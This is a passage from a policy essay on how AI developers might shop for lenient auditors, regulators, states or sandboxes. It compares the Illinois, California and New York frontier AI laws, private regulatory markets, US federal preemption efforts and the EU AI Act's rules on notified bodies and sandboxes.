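| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| Can pay depend on the findings? | It could in practice | Only on accuracy, from the second year | No |
| Limit on repeat hiring | Three years in a row | The plant had no choice | None in the audit rules |
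| Repeat checks | Little oversight | 20 percent of readings | None in the audit rules |

Illinois auditors may still behave better than Gujarat's did. Few companies will need these audits, their reports will attract attention, and an established auditor has a reputation to lose. The developer also has to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, so it can't withhold a bad one entirely. But it can dispute a draft or hire a different auditor the following year.

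Outsiders may have trouble judging whether an auditor was lenient. The developer can redact the published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see that version. If the state can't compare the full report with the developer's records, it will have difficulty checking the auditor's work.

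The developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, including following that framework. The Act lists ten subjects for the framework but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Even a strict auditor could therefore give a clean report to a developer with weak standards.

A bad report doesn't keep a model off the market either. The requirement is closer to disclosure than to approval, which reduces the gain from finding a lenient auditor. The report could still matter to customers, investors or the Illinois attorney general. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic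 both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. They may have wanted a credible outside check or expected the audits to be a small burden.

### Private regulators competing for developers

Some proposals would give private reviewers much more power. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, want governments to license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. Governments would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the regulators would work out how to achieve them. The regulators could write rules, monitor companies and, with government authorization, impose fines. Clark works at Anthropic, which could become a customer of such regulators.

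The proposal deliberately lets developers choose and switch regulators. Hadfield and Clark think governments lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, and that competition would attract money and engineers to regulation. A regulator with a better automated test, for instance, could win business by checking a model faster. In their plan, regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because every licensed regulator would have to meet the government's targets.

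Hadfield and Clark's main safeguard against laxity is the threat of losing the license. A government would evaluate each regulator before licensing it, audit its results, and suspend or revoke its license if it lowered its standards to win clients. They also suggest limiting market share, so that no regulator becomes too large to replace, and they expect competitors to report each other's cheating. Supervising five or ten private regulators might also be easier for a government than supervising 1,000 AI companies.

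These safeguards depend on how well a government can measure results. It can count car crashes and compare the companies under each regulator, but it can't wait for several biological attacks to find out which regulator missed a dangerous model. For that risk, Hadfield and Clark propose a group of experts to judge whether a private regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model can't help someone make such a weapon. Judging the quality of tests is the technical task that governments were supposed to struggle with, and if the experts get it wrong, regulators can compete by testing less.

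Hadfield and Clark acknowledge several of these problems. They warn that there may be too few AI companies to support a competitive market, that regulators may collude with clients, and that governments may not pay for proper oversight. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were protected from liability for errors and had no formal government oversight. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, after which investigators criticized how the government supervised safety work it had left to the manufacturer.

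*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how governments should pay private regulators. A regulator can invest in good testing or save the money and catch nothing. Developers see which it has done before deciding how safely to work. Some always work safely, some never do, and others work safely only if their regulator has invested.

To see why the form of payment matters, suppose good testing costs a regulator $1 million per developer and the government offers the regulator $3 million.

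- If the payment is flat, the regulator keeps $3 million without investing and $2 million if it invests, so it doesn't invest.
- If the government pays only for catching unsafe developers, good testing can defeat itself. Developers who know the regulator will catch them work safely, which leaves it with nobody to catch and a loss of $1 million. It does better by not investing, and the developers then stop working safely.
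- If the government always pays except when it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behavior, the regulator earns $2 million by investing. If it doesn't invest and the developers become unsafe, it keeps the $3 million only if the government fails to notice.

Bova and colleagues call payments for catching developers "bounty incentives" and recommend the last arrangement, which they call "vigilant incentives". In the example, vigilant incentives work only if the government discovers more than a third of the failures. If it discovers only one in four, a regulator that doesn't invest still expects to keep $2.25 million. Bova and colleagues likewise conclude that the government needs a strong ability to monitor AI companies itself. They also warn that generous payments can produce too much regulation where the risks are low.

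The model is better at explaining why regulators might neglect their work than at explaining forum shopping. Its developers choose how safely to work, but they can't switch to a more lenient regulator. In Hadfield and Clark's market, a developer facing a strict regulator could switch to another one instead of becoming safer. The model's incentive also comes from the government, while Hadfield and Clark's regulators earn fees from developers. A vigilant incentive would have to outweigh the fees a regulator could gain by being lenient, which might make it much more expensive.

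### Verification organizations in state law

Several American states have considered a milder version of this idea, in which the state recognizes private bodies, called independent verification organizations, as qualified to assess AI systems. Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, backed California's SB 813, a bill that stalled in 2025. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that, under the bill, companies would volunteer for certification against a higher standard of care and receive some protection from legal liability in return.

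That protection would have made a certificate valuable even if customers ignored it, giving developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. People harmed by an AI system could also have had less chance of compensation because a certifier that the developer had chosen and paid had approved it. Supporters can answer that companies need some reward for volunteering, and that a state can withdraw recognition from a certifier that abuses its position. But the credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent for combining legal protection with fees from the companies under review.

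California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a weaker version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. An earlier draft would have set separate standards for legal compliance and for more advanced safety. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the organizations in that draft "super-auditors". The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require developers to hire a verification organization. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

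The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the application requirements and the criteria for choosing these organizations. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing them, including for conflicts of interest. An organization may accept market-rate fees from the developer it assesses, but the fees can't depend on the result, and the organization can't depend on the developer for its operations or management. As in Illinois, the developer can still choose the organization and decide whether to hire it again. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive.

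Other states have been more cautious or have not finished legislating. In a press release welcoming the law, Fathom (2026) reported that Virginia ordered a study of verification organizations in April 2026 and that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot program. Minnesota lawmakers introduced a bill in March to license such organizations, and FastDemocracy's *HF 4544* (2026) lists referral to a committee as its last action. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would have licensed competing organizations and held them to one public standard for reducing catastrophic risk, according to Fathom.

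Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman argues that a competitive market of verifiers, accountable for real-world outcomes, can keep up with AI better than fixed rules can. California's law provides for competition more clearly than for that kind of accountability. Each verification organization must report annually on its methods and on any changes to its governance or to funding that affects its independence. It doesn't have to list the developers it refused to approve or those that ended an assessment early. A developer could drop one organization after a critical draft and hire another, and neither would have to mention it in its annual report.

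## Which state's rules follow a product

A developer that dislikes its auditor can hire another, but moving out of a strict state may help much less, because that state's rules may still apply to everything the developer sells there.

Under a home-state rule, one state's law governs a company's conduct everywhere. Depending on the subject, that may be the state where the company is chartered, builds its products or tests them. Under a market-state rule, each state's law governs whatever reaches people there, wherever it came from.

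Suppose the maker of the hiring system is headquartered in a strict state, where it also earns $12 million of its $100 million in yearly profit. Complying with that state's rules costs $2 million a year. Under a home-state rule, the company can avoid the rules by moving, and a $5 million move pays for itself in two and a half years. Under a market-state rule, the company must still comply after moving unless it stops selling in the state and gives up the $12 million a year. A home-state rule also lets the company sell in every state with one approval, which a market-state rule allows only if the states agree to accept each other's approvals.

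### Incorporating in Delaware

American company law uses a home-state rule. Courts apply the law of the state that issued a company's charter to disputes between its shareholders and managers, even if the company has no office there. A company can change states with a shareholder vote and some paperwork. About two thirds of the Fortune 500 have chosen Delaware, and company taxes and fees supply more than a fifth of the state's revenue.

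William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that Delaware attracted companies by favoring managers over shareholders, since managers choose where to incorporate. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards. Ralph Winter, a law professor, replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose home state let managers cheat them. The company would then have more trouble raising money and be easier for a rival to take over, so managers would prefer a state whose law investors liked.

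Researchers have found some support for each side. In *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?*, Daines (2001) found that Delaware companies were worth more, relative to their assets, than similar companies elsewhere. But in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, Subramanian (2004) found the difference only among small companies, and only until 1996. In *Firms' Decisions Where to Incorporate*, Bebchuk and Cohen (2003) found that states with stronger protections against takeovers kept more of their local companies and attracted more from outside. This fits Cary's account better, because such protections help managers keep their jobs.

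Companies have recently begun to leave Delaware. In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's Tesla pay package, worth up to $56 billion. SpaceX, which Musk controls, moved its charter to Texas the next month, and Tesla's shareholders voted in June to move Tesla's there too. Dropbox and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz chose Nevada. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder to challenge deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. In May Texas let public companies block some lawsuits by shareholders who own less than 3 percent of the stock. Delaware's supreme court restored Musk's pay in December 2025, but the looser rules remain in place.

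Even if Winter is right about shareholders, his argument offers little reassurance about AI, because rejected job applicants can't push down a company's share price the way investors can.

### Products that meet the strictest standard

A product usually has to meet the rules of the state where it is sold. California requires a warning on products containing chemicals that it considers a cause of cancer or birth defects. People in other states see the same labels because it's often cheaper for a manufacturer to label everything than to label only the goods it ships to California. Josephson uses this example in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* to explain how a strict state's rules can spread without any other state adopting them.

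The political scientist David Vogel named the "California effect" in 1995 after the spread of strict car emission rules. In 1970 Congress allowed California to set tougher limits than the rest of the country. It tightened the national limits to California's level in 1990, and by 1994 twelve eastern states wanted to adopt California's next set of limits. The rules spread mostly through legislation. Car manufacturers had long built separate models for California, which shows that they don't always apply the strictest standard everywhere. California also needed federal permission for its rules, and in June 2025 Congress and President Trump withdrew it for several newer ones.

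Josephson borrows five conditions for this kind of spread from the law professor Anu Bradford. The jurisdiction with the strict rule needs a large market, the ability to enforce its rules and the political will to make them. The target of the rule must be hard to move elsewhere, and making separate versions must cost more than making one. Josephson estimated that a California rule based on the computing power used in training had only about a 20 percent chance of spreading this way, partly because a developer could release a less-trained version of its model in California. He also doubted that the state had the will to pass such a rule, but it has since passed one.

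Companies can also delay a launch in the strict market or leave it. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold point out that Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them, but that Apple and Meta have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Withdrawal protects residents from products the rules would forbid, but it also deprives them of good products.

### Factories and pollution

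Which state's pollution rules apply mostly depends on where the factory is, so a manufacturer can move to a lax state and still sell in a strict one. If home-state rules cause a race to the bottom, it should be visible in pollution regulation.

Companies respond to such rules. Under the Clean Air Act, counties that failed national air standards had to regulate polluters more strictly. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) estimates that between 1972 and 1987 these counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries compared with counties that met the standards. Some of those jobs probably moved to other counties, so the figure isn't a national loss.

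There is less evidence that states then weaken their rules to compete. List and Gerking (2000), in *Regulatory Federalism and Environmental Protection in the United States*, found no general decline in environmental quality after the Reagan administration gave states more discretion. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Strategic Interaction and the Determination of Environmental Policy across U.S. States*, found that states tightened their policies in response to strict neighbors more than they loosened them in response to lax ones. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, found that states both tightened and relaxed their enforcement in response to their competitors' enforcement. Woods (2006), however, in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found that states relaxed their enforcement of surface-mining law when it was tougher than their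 competitors'.

States also had reason to be lax when their pollution harmed people in other states. Sigman (2005) estimated in *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies* that water quality was about 4 percent worse downstream of states that ran their own water-permit programs. An AI developer's home state could have a similar incentive, since it gains the jobs and tax revenue while most users live elsewhere.

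These studies cover a period when federal law set minimum standards for air and water. Their mostly reassuring results may not carry over to AI, where states compete without a comparable federal minimum.

### Uber's move to Arizona

On December 14, 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the testing permit California required. The permit cost $150, and 20 companies already had one. Uber argued that its cars didn't count as autonomous because an employee sat behind the wheel to monitor them. A week later the state revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber trucked them to Arizona, which required no permit, and Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed them.

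California had invited Uber to apply for a permit, and the company got one in March 2017. Since California hadn't refused a permit, Uber's move to Arizona was closer to regulatory arbitrage than to a search for a more lenient decision. Uber was avoiding a rule it said didn't apply, along with California's requirement to report crashes and the times when the person at the wheel had to take over.

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's cars in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. The employee at the wheel had been looking at a phone. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days later.

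The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents for the federal government, named the employee's distraction as the probable cause in its 2019 report. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. The board recommended that Arizona require developers to apply before testing and have experts evaluate the applications, which would include a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators. It also criticized federal regulators for leaving safety assessments voluntary.

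The investigation supports the view that Arizona's oversight was too weak, but it doesn't show that California's permit would have saved Herzberg. California also allowed tests with a single employee at the wheel, and its permit process might not have revealed how poorly Uber supervised its tests.

Uber could choose where to test because what it learned from driving in Tempe would be useful in any city. It would still have needed California's permission to run a taxi service in San Francisco. A market-state rule on sales therefore leaves developers free to shop for a place to test, and the people who live there bear the risk.

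State permits for driverless cars still differ in 2026:

- California has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public use. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs approval from the state's utilities commission.
- Arizona requires no permit for testing with a driver. A company running cars without one has to certify that they meet the state's requirements and file a plan for dealing with police and emergency crews.
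- Texas began requiring state authorization for commercial driverless vehicles in May 2026. The application relies largely on the company's own statements, but the state can suspend a company whose vehicles endanger the public.

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, before the Texas requirement took effect. At the time, its ride service around San Francisco used human drivers. A lenient state can attract the first launch even if it can't approve cars for other states.

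### State laws for the most capable models

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of the most capable AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as the Illinois law. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the revenue threshold, so a developer can't avoid these laws by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

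Illinois and the other two states all require a large developer to publish and follow its own risk framework, and to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The table compares some of the other terms.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
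| Filing needed to operate in the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the laws depends on where a developer has its headquarters. New York's applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reads each of the three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state. A company that moved from San Francisco to Austin would therefore keep the same duties unless it also cut off its users in California.

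Complying with one state's law doesn't satisfy the others. Each state's attorney general can sue under that state's law, and a developer with users in all three must meet New York's 72-hour deadline even though California allows 15 days. Some duties are also hard to confine to one state, since a framework published for California can be read anywhere.

A company can more easily move a model out of a state's reach if it uses the model only internally. New York's law requires developers to report on the risks of internal use, but it doesn't cover a model that a company trains and runs entirely in other states and never releases. California's law doesn't have the same limit, but a company that moved all work on an unreleased model out of the state would have a better argument that California had no authority over the model.

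The state laws could also fail in court. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that some state AI bills may be unconstitutional because they impose costs on the rest of the country that far exceed their local benefits. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a related challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Requiring AI developers to publish information seems less intrusive than regulating how farmers elsewhere house their animals, but the Court hasn't ruled on an AI law of this kind.

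### Have the states raced to the bottom?

So far, the states have mostly copied each other. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes a common template in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three states coordinated. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. How California applies its law may therefore matter well beyond the state, as Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*.

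Copying between states has sometimes weakened the rules. The bill New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, and the final text dropped that ban and cut the penalties to a tenth. It is much closer to California's law, although New York kept a shorter reporting deadline. Illinois then added audits in its own law. Nothing in this sequence suggests that a state gave way because a developer threatened to move its headquarters, but New York still dropped the provision most like an approval requirement.

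Many critics of state AI laws worry that strict rules will spread, which is nearly the opposite of a race to the bottom. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* objects to Nevada's and Illinois's bans on AI mental health care, saying they put lives at risk during a shortage of mental health workers. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, complain that a few large states are imposing their will on the whole country.

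The objection about representation is fair, because Ohio residents have no say in a California law that changes the products they can buy. But they have just as little say when a lenient state tests or approves a system that later harms them.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three laws and is more favorable to them. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

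### Choosing a federal standard instead

All three laws contain a clause that may let a developer follow a federal standard instead of some state duties. California's and New York's clauses cover only the reporting of critical safety incidents. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), the Illinois clause also covers the developer's risk framework and outside audits.

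The process has three steps:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than," the state's own. In Illinois, it must also require comparable outside audits.
2. The developer declares to the state that it will follow the federal standard.
3. The state treats the developer as complying with the matching state duties for as long as it meets the federal standard. If it falls short, it has broken state law.

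Suppose a federal agency required incident reports within five days. California could designate that rule, because five days is stricter than its own limit of 15. New York would have to decide whether five days was substantially equivalent to its limit of 72 hours. If it decided that it wasn't, the developer could use the federal rule in California but would still owe New York a report within 72 hours.

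Choosing the federal standard is a mild form of forum shopping. The developer can choose between two sets of requirements and later withdraw its choice, but it can't choose a standard the state considers clearly weaker. Even if the federal agency is lenient, the state's attorney general could still sue the developer for failing to meet the federal standard. New York also requires the developer to send the state copies of its federal incident reports.

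The main weakness of these clauses is that they rely on state officials to judge equivalence. Morrison Foerster notes that the officials have broad discretion, so an agency under political pressure could accept a federal standard that is weaker in practice. California and New York must withdraw a designation if the standard no longer qualifies, but that depends on someone noticing the change. The clauses are untested because Congress hasn't passed a comprehensive AI law.

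Another Illinois bill would give developers a wider choice. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer that had written a suitable safety protocol could satisfy the state's requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's safety and security rules or by signing a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. The developer could then choose the easiest of the state, EU and federal options. A privately negotiated agreement with a friendly agency might be less demanding than the EU's rules.

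### State sandboxes

Some states offer relief from their own rules. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can agree to relax particular rules for a company that tests a product under supervision. In January 2026 Utah announced such an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances such as opioid painkillers. Patients pay $4 a renewal. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can act alone in that class. Supporters hope that fewer patients will run out of medicine if renewals are quicker, while many doctors worry that the system will miss side effects or a change in a patient's condition.

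A Utah agreement doesn't allow the company to treat patients in Nevada, and it doesn't bind the federal Food and Drug Administration, so one approval is enough to start a pilot but not to sell nationally. Companies would have a much stronger reason to shop for a lenient sandbox if other states agreed to honor its approval, since approval from the most permissive state could then open the whole market.

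A sandbox in one state can still affect what happens in others. Texas opened one in January 2026 that allows tests of up to 36 months. A developer could run its test in whichever state asks for the least evidence, then present the results to regulators elsewhere. Those regulators can protect themselves by asking how the test measured harm and whether another state had turned it down.

### The executive order against state AI laws

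On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that conflict with national policy. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump used other kinds of pressure. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge laws that were more than "minimally burdensome" and told the Commerce Department to list objectionable ones. He also threatened to withhold broadband grants and other federal money. The White House said it wouldn't target laws that protect children or prevent fraud.

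Dunne credits the order with helping to roll back or narrow laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but the evidence is stronger for some of these states than for others. Texas had narrowed its main AI law by June 2025, six months before the order, and its legislature held no regular session in 2026. In Utah, the White House told lawmakers it opposed a bill on the most capable models, and the bill failed. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law on high-risk AI systems, and a court suspended enforcement of the law. But Colorado had already postponed that law in 2025, so its legislators had doubts before the order.

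The order didn't stop the three states with laws on the most capable models. Hochul signed New York's eight days later, and Illinois passed its law in 2026. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that by June the White House had given no indication that it had sued a state under the order or withheld money. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit group, told the AP that states had introduced more AI bills than the year before, including some by Republicans. In December a technology trade group also found bipartisan interest (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

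If a state weakens its law to keep its broadband money, it is responding to federal pressure, not competing for developers. Stopping companies from moving would not prevent this, even though the result may look like a race to the bottom.

### Lobbying for a lenient federal rule

AI companies can also ask Congress to replace state laws with a single federal one, and the usual argument for this is cost. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that differing state rules are expensive and confusing and that a federal law should override them. A developer could make this argument without wanting weak rules, since following one strict law could cost less than following several state laws.

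Political scientists sometimes use the term "venue shopping" for taking a cause to whichever level of government seems most sympathetic. A developer that lobbies Congress to preempt state rules is asking for new law that will bind its competitors too, and it may lose. In forum shopping, a developer instead chooses who will decide its own case under existing law. If the lobbying succeeds, preemption leaves the developer with fewer reviewers to choose from than before.

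When Countrywide changed its charter, it chose a bank supervisor with stronger powers to override state law, but only its own position changed. A preemption law would change every developer's position, so a weak law would do more damage than a single company's move. While states keep their powers, a strict state can protect its residents from another state's leniency, but after preemption those residents depend on the federal rule.

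The content of that rule therefore matters more than the motives of the companies that want it. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have blocked some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Yet the draft's transparency and incident-reporting duties resembled California's and New York's, according to LawAI, a legal research organization. A developer that supported the draft to escape those states' duties would have gained little at first, but for three years states would have had less freedom to respond if the federal rules proved too weak.

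## Choosing a reviewer under the EU AI Act

The European Union already has a single AI law for its whole market, which is what some AI companies want from the US Congress. The AI Act covers all 27 member countries, so a developer can't find weaker rules by moving from one to another. But national authorities and private assessors apply much of the Act, and some may be more lenient than others.

The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems have not taken effect yet. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems with certain high-risk uses, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Omnibus took effect three days after its publication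 on July 24, 2026. The Omnibus's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries that were slow to set up their authorities. The system is therefore largely untested. The Act's text shows what a developer may do, but not how much reviewers will differ or how often developers will take advantage of those differences.

### Systems that developers assess themselves

The maker of the hiring system would not need anyone's permission to sell it in the EU. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, including hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, developers assess their own systems, according to *Article 43*, the European Commission's guide to that part of the Act.

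In a self-assessment, the developer checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies, and confirms that its design process and plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and, in most areas, registers the system in an EU database.

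A developer that assesses itself has no reason to look for a lenient assessor. But self-assessment protects the public less than even a lenient outside assessor might, because nobody independent has to examine the system before people are exposed to it. National market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, can investigate only later. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these seven areas, but it has to consider whether there are enough assessors.

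The eighth area is biometrics, which covers remote identification, sorting people by physical traits, and emotion recognition. Developers can assess these systems themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognizes as a way to comply) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body. The standards are late, so more developers could need a notified body at first. Once the standards exist, a developer that expects trouble from every notified body could fully apply them and avoid outside assessment.

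AI in a regulated product follows the procedure in that product's own law. Some of these laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it applies the relevant standards. Under the Omnibus, adding high-risk AI to such a product doesn't by itself trigger an outside assessment, but to assess the product itself, the manufacturer must also apply standards covering all of the Act's requirements for the AI.

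A developer may also conclude that its system isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This is closer to regulatory arbitrage between categories than to forum shopping. The developer must document its reasoning and register the system. However, the Omnibus removed the duty to include a summary of that reasoning in the EU database, so outsiders will find it harder to spot a doubtful claim, although authorities can still ask for the full reasoning.

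### The choice of notified body

Under Article 43, a developer of a biometric system that needs outside assessment "may choose any of the notified bodies", including one in another country. One certificate is enough for the whole EU market. It lasts up to four years, and the notified body can renew it after a reassessment.

In practice, developers may have fewer reviewers to choose from. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, explains that a country must verify a body and report it to the Commission and the other member states before the body can assess systems under the Act. Each designation covers only certain types of AI. The Omnibus created separate codes for the three kinds of biometric system and for different technologies, including AI agents. A developer cannot choose between reviewers if only one body has the codes for its system.

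To increase capacity, the Omnibus lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also check the AI in them, if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028, according to the marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk requirements for products begin about six months later. Having few bodies limits forum shopping but could cause a backlog like the one in medical devices.

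Notified bodies have considerable discretion over how much testing to do, so two bodies could follow the same procedure and examine the same system very differently. A body can ask the developer for more evidence, and if it isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, it has to run its own. A lenient body may be satisfied sooner. Bodies can also ask for access to the trained model, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

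The Act removes most of this choice for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, because a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. For other systems, the Commission has to investigate when there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence. If the body falls short and its home country fails to correct the problem, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the body's designation. These powers could remove a careless body, but a competent one can still be more lenient than its rivals.

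### Applying again after a refusal

The Act does more to discourage repeat applications than to stop a developer from choosing a lenient body. The table shows how four of the Act's rules affect each practice for biometric systems.

| Rule | Choosing a lenient body | Trying another body after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of notified body (Article 43) | Allowed | Not restricted |
| Declaration about other applications (Annex VII) | Not restricted | Possibly barred if the application is the same |
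| Sharing of refusals (Article 45) | Not restricted | Allowed, but the next body should know |
| Retraining after a failure over training data (Annex VII) | Not restricted | Barred until the developer retrains the system |

A developer applying to a notified body must declare in writing "that the same application has not been lodged with any other notified body." This stops it from applying to several bodies at once and using whichever approval comes first. It's less clear whether a developer can apply to another body after a refusal. Read literally, the declaration also covers refused applications, so the developer couldn't honestly sign it. But the rule may be meant only for pending applications. Even on the stricter reading, a developer could revise its documentation and argue that the application was no longer the same.

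The AI Act relies on notified bodies to inform each other of earlier refusals, whereas the EU's medical device law makes developers disclose them. A body that refuses, suspends or withdraws a certificate must tell the other bodies. It must also give bodies that assess the same types of AI relevant information about the problems. The next body can therefore ask whether the developer has fixed the fault, but it can still approve the system.

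Sharing refusals can't stop a developer from going to the most lenient body first, and if that body approves, there is no refusal to share. A developer that expects a refusal might also withdraw its application before the decision, much as Colonial Bank left its supervisor before a formal order. Article 45 doesn't require notified bodies to tell each other about withdrawn applications.

The retraining rule is stronger but applies only when a system fails because of its training data. The developer must then retrain the system before applying for a new assessment, so the next body judges a changed system. The Act has no matching rule for other faults, such as poor human oversight.

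The body that issued a certificate also assesses later changes to the system and decides whether they require a full new assessment, so a developer cannot take a risky update to a more lenient body. But a developer that chose a lenient body at the start keeps it, just as patent owners with related cases stayed before Judge Albright.

### The choice of sandbox

Each EU country must have a regulatory sandbox for AI by August 2, 2027, a year later than the original deadline, though countries can share one. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, predicts "sandbox arbitrage" because countries have wide discretion over how to run their sandboxes and hope to attract AI businesses with them. A sandbox could gain a reputation for leniency if its staff are friendly to the industry or know much less about the technology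 than the developers do. Ahern points to uneven enforcement of EU data protection law as a warning. She had little direct evidence about AI sandboxes because only one was running at the time.

Two of Ahern's own points suggest that a lenient sandbox may not be worth much. She concludes that the AI Act and other laws still apply inside an AI sandbox, whereas some financial technology sandboxes relax the rules during a test. The authority running the sandbox also can't certify that a system complies or give it a presumption of conformity, which would make other authorities treat it as compliant unless they had reason not to. It can give the developer written proof of what was done in the sandbox and an exit report on the results. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take these documents "positively into account", but they can still find that the system breaks the law.

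A lenient sandbox could still help a developer in two ways. Authorities can't fine a developer under the Act if it follows the agreed plan and the sandbox authority's guidance in good faith, so lenient guidance may let it do less without risking a fine. The exit report may also be the only outside opinion on a self-assessed system before it goes on sale, so the maker of the hiring system could use a favorable report from a lenient country to defend itself if a stricter country investigates. A developer of a biometric system would gain less from such a report if it still had to satisfy a notified body.

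A developer that gets an unfavorable exit report from one sandbox may find it easy to move to another whose authority hasn't seen the report. The Commission and the European AI Board, which represents the member countries, need the developer's agreement to see an exit report. An authority that stops a test because of a serious risk must inform the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. But the Act's main articles on sandboxes don't require the AI Office to warn other sandboxes.

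Places in sandboxes may also be scarce. When Ahern surveyed the EU in June 2025, only Spain's sandbox was open, and it had accepted 12 of 44 applicants. Five other countries were preparing sandboxes, while 16 had published no detailed plans. Ahern also thinks many developers may stay away, because they would have to show regulators their trade secrets and weaknesses and would remain liable for harm to others. If she is right, many developers won't shop among sandboxes for lenient approval.

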